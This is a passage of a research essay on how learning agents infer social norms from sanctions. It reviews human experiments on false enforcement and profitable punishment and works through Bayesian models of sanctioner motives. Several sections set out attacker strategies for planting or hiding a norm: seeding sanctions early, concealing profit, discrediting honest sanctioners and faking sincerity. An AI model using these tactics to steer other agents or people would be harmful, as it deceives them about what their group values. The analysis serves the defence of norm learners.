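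As noted earlier, an attacker with 20% of the opportunities can make the Bayesian learner 99% sure of a false norm against X after about 34 opportunities. If everyone else in the group learns from the same log and starts to sanction X on 30% of opportunities, the rate they expect in a group with that norm, new log entries will still support the norm even after the attacker leaves. The learners' belief was false when they formed it, because honest agents were sanctioning X only 5% of the time, but the same belief now correctly predicts how often agents sanction X.

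If agents see different parts of the log, some may adopt the norm before others. When a fraction $q$ of the group has adopted it and the rest still sanction X only by mistake, the overall rate of sanctions is

$$0.30\,q+0.05\,(1-q)=0.05+0.25\,q.$$

This exceeds the learner's threshold of 14.6% when $q$ is above about 38%, so the norm can sustain itself without the attacker once about two in five agents believe in it. The attacker also needs fewer opportunities if some honest agents already enforce the norm. If about a fifth of them did, it could create the norm with 5% of the opportunities, half of what it would need alone.

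### What an inferred norm can be wrong about

Suppose a learner infers that a group has a norm against X. It could be right or wrong about any of the following:

- **Sanctions:** whether members will punish X.
- **Conduct:** whether most members avoid X.
- **Endorsement:** whether most members privately disapprove of X.

In real groups, public enforcement of a norm can be a poor guide to private behavior and support. *The Emperor's Dilemma* (Centola, Willer and Macy, 2005) cites a study by Kitts of five vegetarian housing cooperatives for students. Members enforced the dietary rules in public but broke them in private, and they overestimated how much support the rules had. A newcomer who inferred a norm against eating meat would be right to expect trouble for cooking it in the shared kitchen, but might be wrong about what the others ate elsewhere and would probably overestimate how many of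 them minded.

Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most members of a group privately reject a norm but each assumes that most of the others accept it. Centola and colleagues cite a study in which students were less comfortable with heavy drinking than they thought other students were, and note that white Americans in the late 1960s greatly exaggerated how many other white Americans supported segregation.

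The learners described so far have little or no direct evidence about endorsement. Vinitsky and colleagues' classifier predicts sanctions, while Oldenburg and Tan's learner infers norms from conduct. Neither can distinguish agents who comply because they approve of the norm from agents who comply for other reasons, as people sometimes do. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* separates endorsing a norm, which involves wanting people to comply for its own sake, from following it for a purely practical reason such as fear of punishment.

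### How early sanctions grow in the Classifier Norm Model

In Allelopathic Harvest, the berry-planting game, the Classifier Norm Model can turn a chance pattern of punishment into a norm that no agent prefers. If early, roughly random zaps happen to spare agents that plant blue berries, the classifiers and the bonus amplify the difference, and the group can end up with a field of blue berries. Vinitsky and colleagues call this amplification a bandwagon effect.

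If agents eat the same number of berries either way, the group earns a third less from eating under a blue norm than under a red or green one. In an all-red or all-green field, half the agents earn double the ordinary reward for each berry and the other half earn the ordinary reward, so the average is 1.5 times what everyone earns in an all-blue field. A blue norm may still be better than no norm, because berries grow slowly in a field of mixed colours.

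Several of Vinitsky and colleagues' measurements suggest that the norm sustains itself once it has formed. The classifiers' accuracy settled quickly when agents received the bonus and penalty, because agents adjusted their zapping to fit the predictions. Accuracy stayed fairly high after the classifiers stopped learning, so the pattern of zapping apparently changed little. Vinitsky and colleagues also estimated how likely agents of each colour were to be zapped, and found that an agent had more to lose by giving up planting, or by switching to the second most common colour, with the model than without it. Fields that were a single colour after 200 million steps mostly stayed that way, though the blue ones drifted slightly, perhaps because no agent preferred blue.

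Agents did not zap less overall as norms formed. They zapped about as much with the model as without it in Allelopathic Harvest, and more with it in Clean Up. The improved earnings must therefore have come from a change in when agents zapped and whom they targeted. An outsider who only counted zaps would have seen no sign of a new norm in Allelopathic Harvest.

A deliberate push early in training could probably work the same way as an accidental one. An attacker that wanted a blue field could zap red and green agents whenever possible and spare blue ones. As the previous section showed, an attacker needs only a small share of the opportunities to zap if honest agents already zap the targeted behaviour almost as often as everything else. Before any norm exists, honest agents zap all colours at similar rates, so the required share is close to zero. In practice, the attacker would also have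 to outweigh any existing accidental imbalance and the other agents' taste for red and green berries.

This is an inference from how the model works, since Vinitsky and colleagues included no attackers. Their blue runs are evidence that the group can settle on an outcome none of its members prefers, but not that one agent can choose the outcome. They acknowledge that in some games the model might select only harmful or deeply unfair norms.

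### Enforcing a norm that one dislikes

Vinitsky and colleagues' agents have no opinion of the norm they enforce, so they need only a bonus to join in. It is harder to explain why people would enforce a norm they privately oppose. Centola and colleagues, who call this false enforcement, suggest that people do it to look sincere. Compliance alone may seem like a bid for approval, so they also rebuke offenders to look like true believers. False enforcement differs from a false sanction because someone who dislikes a norm may still believe that the group disapproves of breaking it.

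Centola and colleagues tested where this motive could lead in a simulation of 1,000 agents on a grid, each with eight neighbours. A few true believers support the norm and always comply. Everyone else is a sceptic who privately opposes it, with a strength of conviction $S_i$ drawn evenly from between 0 and 0.38. Let $p_i$ be the fraction of agent $i$'s neighbours who are pressing others to comply, minus the fraction pressing others to deviate. A sceptic

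$$\text{complies if } p_i>S_i,\qquad\text{and also enforces if } p_i>S_i+0.125.$$

The extra 0.125 represents the burden of enforcement. True believers enforce only while more than one of their eight neighbours deviates. Sceptics who have not given in can press others to deviate if their convictions are strong enough and enough of their neighbours comply.

At the start nobody enforces the norm and every sceptic deviates. Suppose three true believers stand in a row and begin to enforce it. A sceptic next to all three has three of eight neighbours pressing it to comply, so $p_i=0.375$ if nobody pushes back. It will enforce the norm itself if its conviction is below 0.25, which is true of about two-thirds of sceptics. The sceptics beyond it then come under the same pressure, and the norm spreads across the grid. Eventually everyone around the true believers complies, so they stop enforcing,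 and the sceptics would keep the norm going even if the true believers left.

When Centola and colleagues placed five true believers together among 995 sceptics, a cascade almost always followed, but the norm did not spread when they scattered the five at random or let every agent see every other. When all agents could see each other, true believers had to make up about a third of the population for the norm to spread. Adding an equal number of sceptics who would never give in did not stop the cascades. In a version where agents decided partly at random, a cascade could start with no true believers.

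Long-distance connections protected the group from cascades. When Centola and colleagues replaced some links between neighbours with links to random agents, cascades became rarer once more than about 1% of links were random, and stopped completely above 10%. A sceptic with distant contacts gets a more representative sample of opinion. Its neighbourhood also overlaps less with the one next to it, so fewer enforcers pressure it at once.

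This suggests that a public log would protect learners better than local observation, since it lets each agent see the whole group, but the bandwagon in Allelopathic Harvest happened with a fully public log. The results probably differ because of how the agents begin and what they count. Centola and colleagues' sceptics start out opposed to the norm and give in only if enforcers make up a sizeable share of the agents they can see. Vinitsky and colleagues' agents start with no view about the norm, and their classifiers respond to any behaviour that draws more zaps than average. A public log therefore gives less protection to a learner that has no initial reason to doubt the norm. Some evidence from people also favours local observation. Kitts found that local ties made members' view of the cooperatives' norms more accurate, because people admitted to their friends that they had broken the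 rules.

Centola and colleagues also let sceptics come to believe in the norm after enforcing it for a long time. This destroyed the norm. The new believers no longer had to prove their sincerity, and their convictions were too weak to make them enforce it on principle, so they put less pressure on their neighbours. In the run they describe, everyone but the true believers was enforcing the norm by step 80, but by step 600 two-thirds of the population refused to comply. The result depends on agents enforcing mainly to hide their doubts. Agents that enforce for a bonus, as in the Classifier Norm Model, would have no reason to stop.

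### Experiments on false enforcement

*The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms* (Willer, Kuwabara and Macy, 2009) tested the model's assumptions about people. In the first experiment, 52 students tasted three cups of non-alcoholic wine from the same bottle, one of which had vinegar added. Before rating the wines, each student saw the ratings of four other tasters, all simulated by a computer, who praised one of the two identical wines and rated the other, on average, below the one with vinegar. Another simulated taster then rated the two identical wines equally. Finally, the students graded everyone's ability as a taster. Half of them, chosen at random, did so in public and the rest in private.

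Of the 51 students whose data survived, 27 conformed to the group by rating the first of the identical wines above the second. Conformers who graded in public gave the dissenter lower marks than they gave the four who had agreed with one another. Conformers who graded in private preferred the dissenter, as did students who had not conformed. The effect of conformity on the grades differed significantly between public and private, but the evidence is thin because only 27 students conformed and they were split between the two conditions. Some conformers may also have honestly preferred the first wine, since 11 students preferred the second against the group's advice.

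A second experiment, with 76 students, replaced the wine with a deliberately meaningless academic passage that the researchers attributed to a Harvard professor. Students who rated it privately gave it an average of 1.56, on a scale where an A counts as 4. Students who rated it publicly, after four simulated readers had praised it, gave it an average of 2.73. As in the wine experiment, students who had praised the passage marked down a dissenting reader when they graded in public, but in private they graded the dissenter about the same as the other readers.

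Willer and colleagues then tested whether enforcement makes people look sincere. They told 45 students about a participant who had praised the same passage in a group discussion. Half the students learned that the participant had given a critic of the passage a low competence score and a supporter a high one. The other half learned that the participant had scored both equally. The students then guessed how the participant had rated the passage in an earlier confidential questionnaire. Those told about the unequal scores guessed 7.73 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.31 for the others. They were also less suspicious that the participant was only pretending to like the passage.

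People who infer endorsement from sanctions can therefore keep such norms alive by mistaking each false enforcer for another true believer. Kim and Zuckerman Sivan point out in *Faking It Is Hard to Do* that this argument implies groups will go on enforcing norms as long as they have insecure members with something to prove.

False enforcement probably has limits. In a pilot version of the wine study, simulated tasters praised the wine that contained vinegar, but the 18 students ignored them and so had no conformity to defend. Willer and colleagues conclude that people may need to be somewhat unsure of their own judgement before they give in to such mild pressure. Grading others also had no downside for participants in these experiments, and people might enforce less if it did. Opinions about wine are not quite norms either, although disagreeing about wine can cause the same embarrassment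 as breaking a norm.

Nobody has tested whether artificial agents sanction others in order to look sincere. An agent trained purely for reward might learn to do this if its partners rewarded it for seeming sincere. In the Classifier Norm Model, however, a group can settle on an unwanted norm without this motive.

### Harmful and arbitrary norms

Punishment can also sustain a norm that leaves the whole group worse off. Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017), in *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, changed the usual contribution game so that giving was wasteful. In groups of four, each unit contributed paid 0.2 units to every member, so the group got back only 0.8 units. Participants contributed an average of 0.7 units per round without punishment and 3.4 when they could punish one another. In a version where the group got back exactly what members contributed, punishment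 raised the average from 1.6 to 5.6.

Most of the punishment came from high contributors and fell on low ones. In the wasteful version, participants who could punish earned 10.8 units less over the experiment, before counting what they spent on punishing. Revenge is an unlikely explanation, since participants did not learn who had punished them and their identifiers changed every round. When asked afterwards, they mostly said they had punished out of fairness or to raise contributions.

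Abbink and colleagues ran a second experiment to test whether people recognised a norm of contributing. New participants read the instructions for the wasteful game and rated how appropriate each possible contribution was, with a reward for giving the most common answer. More than half rated contributing nothing as very inappropriate. That figure includes participants who had read about a game without punishment, so the option to punish did not create the norm. People seem to have carried it over from situations where contributing helps.

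Some of these participants also saw the first 19 rounds of a real group's game. Among the 30 who saw games with punishment, those who saw more of it disapproved more strongly of contributing nothing (a rank correlation of −0.665 between punishment and approval). This is fairly direct evidence that people treat punishment as a sign of what a group disapproves of. But the 30 participants saw only 15 different games, and groups that punished more may also have contributed more, so the judgements may partly reflect the contributions participants saw. The reward also means that participants were predicting one another's answers, so a group with pluralistic ignorance could have answered the same way.

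Rewards, like punishment, can support a wasteful norm. *Even Bad Social Norms Promote Positive Interactions* (Kamijo, Kira and Nitta, 2020) found that participants made more inefficient contributions when they could reward one another.

An arbitrary norm can even be useful. In *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2021) simulated groups of eight agents that collected berries, one kind of which was poisonous. Eating it cut the reward for later berries from 4 points to 1, but only after 100 time steps, so agents had trouble working out what had harmed them. In some runs the poisonous berry was taboo. An agent that ate it changed colour, which everyone except that agent could see. Normally, an agent that punished another lost 20 points and its target lost 35, but anyone who punished an agent that had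 broken the taboo gained 15 points instead.

The agents did better with the taboo on the poisonous berry than without it, because punishment came much sooner than the effects of the poison. They did better still when the researchers added a second taboo, on a harmless berry. Köster and colleagues explain that agents must learn which berry each taboo forbids, but spotting and punishing offenders takes the same skill for every taboo. The taboo on the harmless berry gave agents more practice at enforcement, which helped the group learn to avoid the poisonous one sooner.

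The agents did not have to use one another's sanctions to infer which berries were taboo, because Köster and colleagues had fixed the taboos and the colour change identified offenders. Even so, the result means that a learner can't reject an inferred norm as false just because it forbids harmless behaviour, since real groups have many such norms and may benefit from them. Nor would it be safe to reject a norm because it harms the group, since Abbink and colleagues' participants found it natural to enforce a harmful one.

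### Was the norm ever falsely inferred?

If a group ends up enforcing a norm, one could object that nobody was wrong to infer it. Members punish X, so there is a norm against X, and a learner that expected punishment was right. On this view, the attacker gave the group a new norm rather than deceiving it about its norms.

The objection is partly right about sanctions. In the Bayesian example, the learners expected others to sanction X on 30% of opportunities, and eventually others did. But the expectation was wrong when the learners formed it, and it would have stayed wrong if they had not acted on it. An agent that avoided X before the expectation became accurate gave something up for no reason.

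People may enforce a norm without endorsing it. A learner that watched Willer and colleagues' public gradings could correctly predict that people who had conformed would mark the dissenter down. But if it concluded that they thought badly of the dissenter, it would be wrong, as the private grades show. Whether a learner needs to know what people endorse, or only what they punish, depends on its purpose. A delivery robot whose only concern is avoiding complaints just needs to predict sanctions. An assistant that tells its user what the neighbours care about needs to know what they endorse. So does an agent deciding whether to punish others, because it could otherwise help enforce a rule that most of the group would be glad to drop.

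This reply doesn't fully answer the objection. If people come to approve of a norm that began with a false sanction, the norm is real in every sense, and a learner that rejected it because of its origin would misjudge the group. It is also unclear what endorsement means for agents like those of Vinitsky and colleagues, which have rewards but no opinions about rules. One could say that they endorse whichever norm would give them the most reward, in which case none of them endorses a blue field. Even so, an agent that expects to be zapped for planting red in a blue field understands its situation correctly.

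False sanctions are easier to detect before the norm catches on, when few agents issue them and most others leave X alone. Afterwards, most sanctions against X come from agents that sincerely believe the group disapproves of it, so a check of the recent log would find nothing false about them. The early part of the log may still show who started the enforcement, but the log cannot show whether members would drop the norm if they knew what the others thought. Finding that out requires learning members' private opinions, and a later section covers methods for doing so.

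## Can a learner discount a sanction by working out why it was given?

Before a planted norm catches on, a learner may be able to detect it from the motives of the agents enforcing it. If a shopkeeper accuses the shop next door of giving customers less than they paid for, customers may wonder whether the neighbour cheats, but also whether the shopkeeper just wants their business. A learner can consider both possibilities through joint inference, which means updating its beliefs about the act and the sanctioner together. The more easily self-interest explains a sanction, the less the learner can infer from it about the act.

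### A worked example

Suppose honest sanctioners punish wrong acts on 80% of opportunities and harmless ones on 5%, where "wrong" means that the group disapproves. Self-interested sanctioners punish both kinds on 70% of opportunities, because all they want is to hurt a competitor. The learner thinks that the act is as likely to be wrong as harmless, and that 20% of sanctioners are self-interested. The probability of a sanction is then

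$$0.8\times0.80+0.2\times0.70=0.78$$

if the act is wrong, and

$$0.8\times0.05+0.2\times0.70=0.18$$

if it is harmless. One sanction therefore raises the probability that the act is wrong from 50% to 0.78/(0.78 + 0.18), or about 81%. If the learner thought that 60% of sanctioners were self-interested, the same sanction would raise it to only about 63%. A learner that took everyone to be honest would reach 94%.

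The sanction also changes what the learner believes about the sanctioner. When 20% of sanctioners are self-interested, the learner's beliefs after one sanction are as follows.

| | Act is wrong | Act is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctioner is honest | 67% | 4% |
| Sanctioner is self-interested | 15% | 15% |

The probability that this sanctioner is self-interested has risen from 20% to 29%. It would have risen to 78% if the learner had known the act was harmless, and fallen to 18% if it had known the act was wrong.

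Joint inference also limits how much one agent can sway the learner by sanctioning repeatedly. Four sanctions from four different agents would make the learner 99.7% sure that the act is wrong, but four from the same agent would make it only 89% sure. If that agent's first sanction was self-interested, the other three probably were too, so they add little evidence. The Classifier Norm Model and the simple Bayesian learner treat these two cases alike.

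### A model of what observers infer

Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025), in *What people learn from punishment*, propose that people reason in roughly this way, with a richer set of motives. In their model, an observer imagines how an authority chooses among possible responses to an act, such as doing nothing, punishing mildly or punishing harshly. The authority values each response $p$ at

$$U(p)=\alpha_{target}\,U_{target}(p)+\alpha_0\,\alpha_{justice}\,U_{justice}(p)+\alpha_1\,\alpha_{self}\,U_{self}(p).$$

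The three $U$ terms are the consequences of the response:

- $U_{target}$ is the harm to the person punished. It is zero if the authority does nothing and more negative the harsher the punishment.
- $U_{justice}$ is highest when the punishment is in proportion to the wrongness of the act. It falls if the punishment is too lenient or too harsh.
- $U_{self}$ is what the authority gains or loses by punishing.

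The weights represent the authority's motives. Its concern for justice, $\alpha_{justice}$, and its selfishness, $\alpha_{self}$, each lie between 0 and 1. Its bias, $\alpha_{target}$, runs from −0.5 for an authority that wants to hurt the target to 0.5 for one that wants to protect it. The other two constants, $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_1$, are the same for every authority.

The observer assumes that the authority usually picks the response it values most but sometimes picks another, with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta U(p))$. A larger $\beta$ means fewer departures from the best choice. After seeing the response, the observer works backwards with Bayes' rule:

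$$P(w,\alpha\mid p)\;\propto\;P(p\mid w,\alpha)\,P(w,\alpha).$$

Here $w$ is the wrongness of the act and $\alpha$ stands for all three motives. Because the observer updates all four quantities at once, what it learns about any one depends on its prior beliefs about the others. For example, a harsh punishment could mean that the act was very wrong, that the authority dislikes the target, or that the authority profits from punishing. An observer that can rule out the last two learns more about how wrong the act was.

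Radkani and colleagues tested the model in three preregistered experiments with 1,254 adults in the United States. They invented societies with unfamiliar acts so that participants' existing opinions would not affect their answers. In one story, Paji catches Tudo "daxing" and can take away all, half or none of Tudo's "jats". Participants rated the wrongness of daxing and Paji's motives on seven-point scales, first without knowing how Paji responded and then for each possible response.

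In the first experiment (358 participants), people learned most from punishment when they knew nothing about the act and believed the authority cared about justice. In that case, they rated punished acts 1.28 points more wrong than unpunished ones. When the story described the authority as not particularly concerned with justice, the difference shrank by 0.59 points, so participants discounted such punishments by nearly half.

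Their judgements of the authority depended just as heavily on the act. If they already knew the act was wrong, they rated an authority that punished it 2.2 points higher on concern for justice than one that did nothing. If they knew it was harmless, they rated the authority that punished about 1.5 points lower.

The second experiment (535 participants) varied whether the authority was the target's ally or competitor. When participants were unsure about the act, they learned more from responses that went against the relationship, such as an ally punishing or a competitor doing nothing. The effect was modest, and only marginally significant when participants were told that the authority was just.

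The third experiment (361 participants) varied whether the authority gained or lost by punishing. People judged an authority that acted against its own interest to be less selfish and more concerned with justice, but the authority's gains and losses made no difference to how wrong they thought the act was. This was a poor test of whether people discount punishment that benefits the authority, because every version of the story had already told participants whether the act was wrong, so they had little to learn from the punishment.

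With settings fitted only to the first experiment, the model predicted changes in participants' beliefs in the other two, with correlations of 0.87 for wrongness and 0.77 for the authority's concern for justice. The better of two simpler models, which predicted each judgement separately from the harm to the target alone, had correlations of 0.70 and 0.45. The full model failed to predict some patterns, including participants' tendency to see disproportionate punishers as selfish even when the punishers gained nothing. Participants were also rating imaginary cases, and people may not act in line with the beliefs they report.

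### Do people discount profitable punishment?

People seem to treat punishment as a message as well as a deterrent. In *Punishment*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues found that people expect punishment to work equally well whether it imposes a loss on the offender or only communicates disapproval. A message of disapproval should be less convincing if the punisher has another reason to send it.

Xiao's *Profit-seeking punishment corrupts norm obedience* (2013) tested this in an experiment where observers judged from a punishment whether someone had lied or told the truth. When people knew that enforcers could profit from punishing, they no longer took a punishment as a sign that the target had broken a norm, and punishment influenced behaviour much less.

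In that experiment, observers did not know what the punished person had done. *Norm-signalling punishment* (Nosenzo, Xiao and Xue, 2022) reports an experiment closer to a norm learner's problem, in which the act was visible but the norm was unclear. The figures here come from this working paper, a version of which appeared in a journal as *The motive matters* (2024). The 883 participants played in groups of three. One player, the agent, chose between a communal project that paid each player £8 and an exclusive one that paid £12 to the agent and one other player but £6 to the third. Before the agent chose, a second player, the principal, could impose a £2 fee on each of the two players who would benefit from the exclusive project.

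In one treatment, the exclusive project left out the principal, so the fee served the principal's interest. In the other, the project left out a passive third player, and the principal would have to pay the fee too. In both, the exclusive project paid the agent more, even after the fee. The agent's payoffs were identical across treatments, so any difference in agents' behaviour must have come from how they saw the principal's situation and motives.

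Nosenzo and colleagues asked participants who did not yet know their role to rate each choice's appropriateness on a five-point scale and to guess the most common rating. The first two rows of the table show how much more appropriate participants found the communal project than the exclusive one.

| | Self-serving, no fee | Self-serving, fee | For a third party, no fee | For a third party, fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
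| Gap in own ratings | 1.75 | 0.73 | 1.44 | 1.38 |
| Gap in guesses of others' ratings | 1.76 | 0.62 | 1.11 | 1.41 |
| Agents choosing the communal project | 47.2% | 47.9% | 38.5% | 55.4% |

A fee on behalf of a third party slightly strengthened the norm that participants thought others held, and many more agents chose the communal project. A self-serving fee weakened that perceived norm and left the overall share of communal choices almost unchanged. It also backfired more often, with 13.4% of agents choosing the communal project only when there was no fee, compared with 4.1% for the third-party fee.

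Discounting alone would not explain why the self-serving fee weakened the norm. In the worked example, a sanction known to be self-interested leaves the learner's belief about the act unchanged, because such a sanctioner punishes right and wrong acts equally. Nosenzo and colleagues suggest that people may see the exclusive project as fair retaliation against a principal who used the fee for selfish ends. If so, the fee changed what participants thought was acceptable, and they may not have been inferring an existing norm. Part of the drop could also reflect a high starting point, since exploiting a principal who has chosen not to impose a fee may look especially mean. But the self-serving fee also left a much weaker norm than the other kind of fee, and that comparison does not depend on the starting point.

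*Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* (Alam and Rai, 2025) reports nine studies, four of them preregistered, of how people behave when punishers profit from punishing. The studies used games in which one player had $20 and could keep it all or split it equally with another. In some versions, a third player could take $5 or $10 from the first, whatever the first had decided. In the first experiment (950 participants), players' odds of sharing were about a third lower when they knew that the punisher would receive a bonus for punishing than when there was no punisher. An unpaid punisher made no difference. These players chose before anyone had punished them, so they were reacting to the payment alone.

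The second experiment (668 participants) lasted 12 rounds and shows what the punishers did. Paid punishers received five cents each time.

| | Unpaid punishers | Paid punishers |
|---|---|---|
| Punished players who kept everything | 51% | 72% |
| Punished players who shared | 8% | 23% |

We can use these rates to calculate how much a learner should discount a paid punisher's sanctions. Unpaid punishers were about 6.4 times as likely to punish selfishness as sharing, and paid punishers about 3.1 times as likely. A learner that started at even odds should therefore be 86% sure that a player had been selfish if the punisher was unpaid, and 76% sure if the punisher was paid. Ignoring paid punishers completely would mean losing useful evidence.

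The players reacted much more strongly than this. Sharing reduced a player's chance of punishment by 49 percentage points with paid punishers and 43 with unpaid ones, so players had slightly more reason to share with paid punishers, yet they shared less. In a third experiment (994 participants), Alam and Rai programmed the punisher to take $10 from every player who kept the money and never to punish one who shared. Sharing increased with both paid and unpaid punishers, but the gap between them did not close, at least within eight rounds of perfectly accurate punishment.

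A fourth experiment (1,011 participants) told some players that the punisher could act only against those who kept everything. This increased sharing under both kinds of punisher, and more so under paid ones. Players may have felt safer, or they may have inferred the game's norm from the rule. The design can't separate these explanations. Alam and Rai report that profitable punishment leads people to expect punishment for sharing and to see the game's norms as self-interested, so both explanations may be partly right.

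People do not seem to foresee that paid punishers can leave them worse off. When Alam and Rai let 399 participants in the receiving role choose their punisher, with instructions to earn as much as possible, 42.5% picked a paid one, 24.5% picked an unpaid one, and the rest chose none. Choosing severe, paid punishers reduced receivers' earnings by about 20% compared with having no punisher. Designers who reward agents for reporting violations could make the same mistake. The reward may bring more reports, but each one will be weaker evidence of a norm.

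### Asking sanctioners to explain themselves

Requiring punishers to give reasons may restore some of the lost information. In *Justification and Legitimate Punishment*, Xiao and Tan (2014) ran an experiment in which one player sent another a message that could be true or false. A third player saw whether it was true and could then punish the sender. When punishing was profitable, most third players punished the sender either way, so a punishment was almost no evidence that the sender had lied. When third players had to explain their decisions, significantly more of them punished only liars. Senders were also more likely to be honest and to see the punishment as legitimate.

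The requirement probably worked because a punisher who fined an honest sender had to admit to greed or make up an excuse. Many people find both uncomfortable, but an artificial agent may not, and a language model can easily produce a plausible excuse. In Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, agents gave a reason with every report, but the badly behaved ones still filed many false reports in two of the three environments. In Magistrali and Shani's experiments, attackers that added a persuasive reason had more influence than silent ones. A learner should therefore treat an explanation as useful only if it contains something that can be checked, such as what the target did and when.

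### Adding motives to an artificial learner

Some of the learners described earlier allow for other motives in a limited way. Cranefield and colleagues' learner includes a probability, $p_{pun}$, that a punishment is unrelated to any norm, but uses the same value for every sanctioner and situation. Tan and Ong's full models come closer to working out why a sanction was given, because they include the onlooker's own desires.

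One modest improvement would be to let $p_{pun}$ depend on what the sanctioner stood to gain. In Allelopathic Harvest, the image in each log entry should often show whether the agent that zapped was competing with its target for a ripe berry. Suppose agents zap a blameless neighbour on 20% of opportunities when they want the same berry and on 2% when they don't. If a norm exists, assume that agents also notice and sanction 30% of violations on its account. Cranefield and colleagues' formula then gives a sanction rate for violations of

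$$0.20+0.80\times0.30=0.44$$

when a berry is at stake and

$$0.02+0.98\times0.30=0.314$$

when none is. A zap over a contested berry multiplies the odds of a norm by 2.2 (0.44/0.20), while a zap with nothing to gain multiplies them by about 16 (0.314/0.02). This would address Vinitsky and colleagues' suspicion that their classifiers start by learning to zap competitors.

The full model from Radkani and colleagues would also handle bias and severity, but it needs more information. The learner would have to know how much each sanction hurts its target and benefits the sanctioner, and start with reasonable beliefs about the sanctioner's motives. It may be able to meet these requirements in a game with visible scores, but on a road or a social network it often cannot tell who benefits from a sanction.

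A language model could instead draw on general knowledge, such as that shopkeepers compete and exes hold grudges. Leibo and colleagues' actors also remember who sanctioned whom. The experiments with language models described so far did not test whether such knowledge or memory would lead a model to discount sanctions that benefit the sanctioner, because they did not vary what the sanctioner stood to gain.

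### How an attacker can hide or imitate a motive

The simplest way for an attacker to get around the defence is to hide what it gains. Suppose a fifth of sanctioners visibly profit from their sanctions, and 60% of these are self-interested, compared with 10% of everyone else, so that 20% are self-interested overall, as in the worked example. A learner that checks for visible gain will put the chance that the act is wrong at 63% after a sanction from someone who visibly profits, and at 87% after one from someone who doesn't. An attacker that conceals its profit therefore does better against this learner than against one that ignores motives, which would put the chance at 81%. A firm could conceal its profit by having an apparently unrelated agent do the sanctioning.

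An attacker that wants to hide a norm can cast doubt on the honest sanctioners, without sanctioning anyone or breaking the norm itself. Suppose it persuades the learner that 60% of sanctioners are self-interested, when the true figure is 20%. The learner would then need sanctions from 14 different agents, instead of five, to raise its belief in the norm from 10% to 99%, even if it ignored the violations that nobody punished.

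If a learner reacted as Nosenzo and colleagues' participants did, an attacker could also undermine a real norm by enforcing it for obvious profit, so that the learner came to associate the norm with greed. This would not work on the Bayesian learner in the worked example, because a self-interested sanction is at worst uninformative to it.

An attacker can also accept a personal loss to look sincere. *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) explains why willingness to punish at a personal loss might be a sign of good character. In the paper's model, people differ in how much they gain by being trustworthy. Those who gain more also have a smaller net loss from punishing selfish people, so they punish more readily, and observers can reasonably trust them more.

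A sanction's cost is a useful signal only if it deters people who would sanction falsely. A sanctioner that gains from the planted norm may still find the cost worth paying. In the earlier example, an attacker with a fifth of the opportunities needed only about seven sanctions to convince the Bayesian learner. If the false norm were worth £700 to a delivery firm, the firm would profit at any price below about £100 per sanction. Few pedestrians would pay that much to sanction a robot, so a price high enough to stop the firm would deter the honest sanctioners first.

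Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2022), in *Modeling punishment as a rational communicative social action*, modelled a punisher who cares how it looks. They gave it an extra reward for making the desired impression:

$$U_{communicative}(a)=U_{base}(a)+\alpha_{reputation}\,P(\text{impression}\mid a).$$

The first term is what the action $a$ is worth to a punisher that doesn't care about its reputation. The second is the probability that the audience forms the impression the punisher wants, multiplied by how much the punisher cares about that. A punisher that wants to seem unselfish will punish more when punishing leaves it worse off and less when punishing brings it a reward, which is the opposite of what it would do if it followed only its direct interests. The audience in this model assumes that punishers ignore their reputation, so it treats the punisher's choices as evidence of its real motives.

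Experiments with people fit part of this account. In one that Radkani and colleagues describe, participants could spend up to 45 cents of a 50-cent endowment to punish someone who had divided money unfairly. They punished more often, and spent more on it, when a future partner in a trust game would see what they did. In another, people were less likely to punish in front of such a partner if they had already had a chance to help someone. Some of the public punishment must have been for show, although people who punish for show may still be punishing behavior the group disapproves of.

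Batistoni, Barclay and Raihani (2022), in *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners*, point out that heavy spending on punishment could make observers doubt the punisher's intentions, because punishment need not come from a cooperative disposition. A learner could likewise allow for sanctioners that anticipate its inferences, and Radkani and colleagues suggest extending their 2025 model to strategic authorities. But a sufficiently capable attacker could anticipate that learner's inferences too.

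The same applies to punishments that look fair. In MIT's *Learning from punishment* (2025), Saxe advises authorities that want to teach a norm to make their punishments look proportionate and concerned for the person punished. This advice is useful to parents and to anyone trying to plant a false norm.

### When learners disagree about the sanctioner

Joint inference can also lead two honest learners who reason correctly from the same evidence to disagree about a sanctioner they initially agreed on. Suppose both give the sanctioner a 20% chance of being self-interested, with the same rates as in the worked example, but one is 95% sure that an act is wrong and the other is 95% sure that it is harmless. After watching the sanctioner punish the act four times, the first learner lowers the chance that the sanctioner is self-interested to 13%, while the second raises it to 75%. The second learner's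 belief that the act is wrong rises only from 5% to 29%, so the two still disagree about the act as well.

Radkani and colleagues found this pattern in people. In a fourth experiment, one group read that daxing was harmful and another that it was harmless. Neither knew anything about the authority, which then punished daxing harshly on four consecutive days. Afterwards, the groups were still two points apart on how wrong daxing was, and they had moved about 1.7 points apart on how much the authority cared about justice. Four punishments did bring the groups into close agreement on both questions when the second group instead started with no view about daxing but believed that the authority was just.

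The groups that stayed divided drew opposite conclusions about the authority, but punishment never convinced participants that the punished act was right. Radkani and colleagues note that this could happen only if observers believed that the authority benefits from suppressing good behaviour. A norm learner might have reason to believe this. If it thought that a sanctioner punished 70% of harmless acts and 30% of wrong ones, a sanction would lower its estimate of the probability that the act was wrong from 50% to 30%. A learner that trusted the same sanctioner would instead think the act more likely to be wrong. An attacker with a bad enough reputation could punish real offences to persuade the distrustful learner that they were acceptable.

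Participants who scored higher on a standard scale of authoritarianism started out with more faith in the imaginary authorities and thought the acts more wrong. In simulations with the model, further punishments preserved or widened this gap. Radkani and Saxe (2023) ran an earlier experiment with 100 participants, reported in a paper also called *What people learn from punishment*. When the authority seemed unconcerned with justice, participants were much more likely to answer that they did not know how wrong the act was.

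Vinitsky and colleagues' agents, by contrast, cannot disagree about whom to trust, because their classifiers ignore who did the sanctioning. If each agent judged motives from its own starting beliefs, the group might no longer learn a shared norm from a shared log. Designers could give every agent the same starting beliefs, but then an attacker that learned to look sincere to one agent would look sincere to all of them.

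## What does comparing several observers catch, and what does it miss?

Working out why one agent sanctioned another is useful only if the sanction took place. Few learners can watch a whole group, so much of a sanction log may come from observers' reports to the learner. An observer can misperceive an event or make one up. If several observers were present, the learner can compare their accounts.

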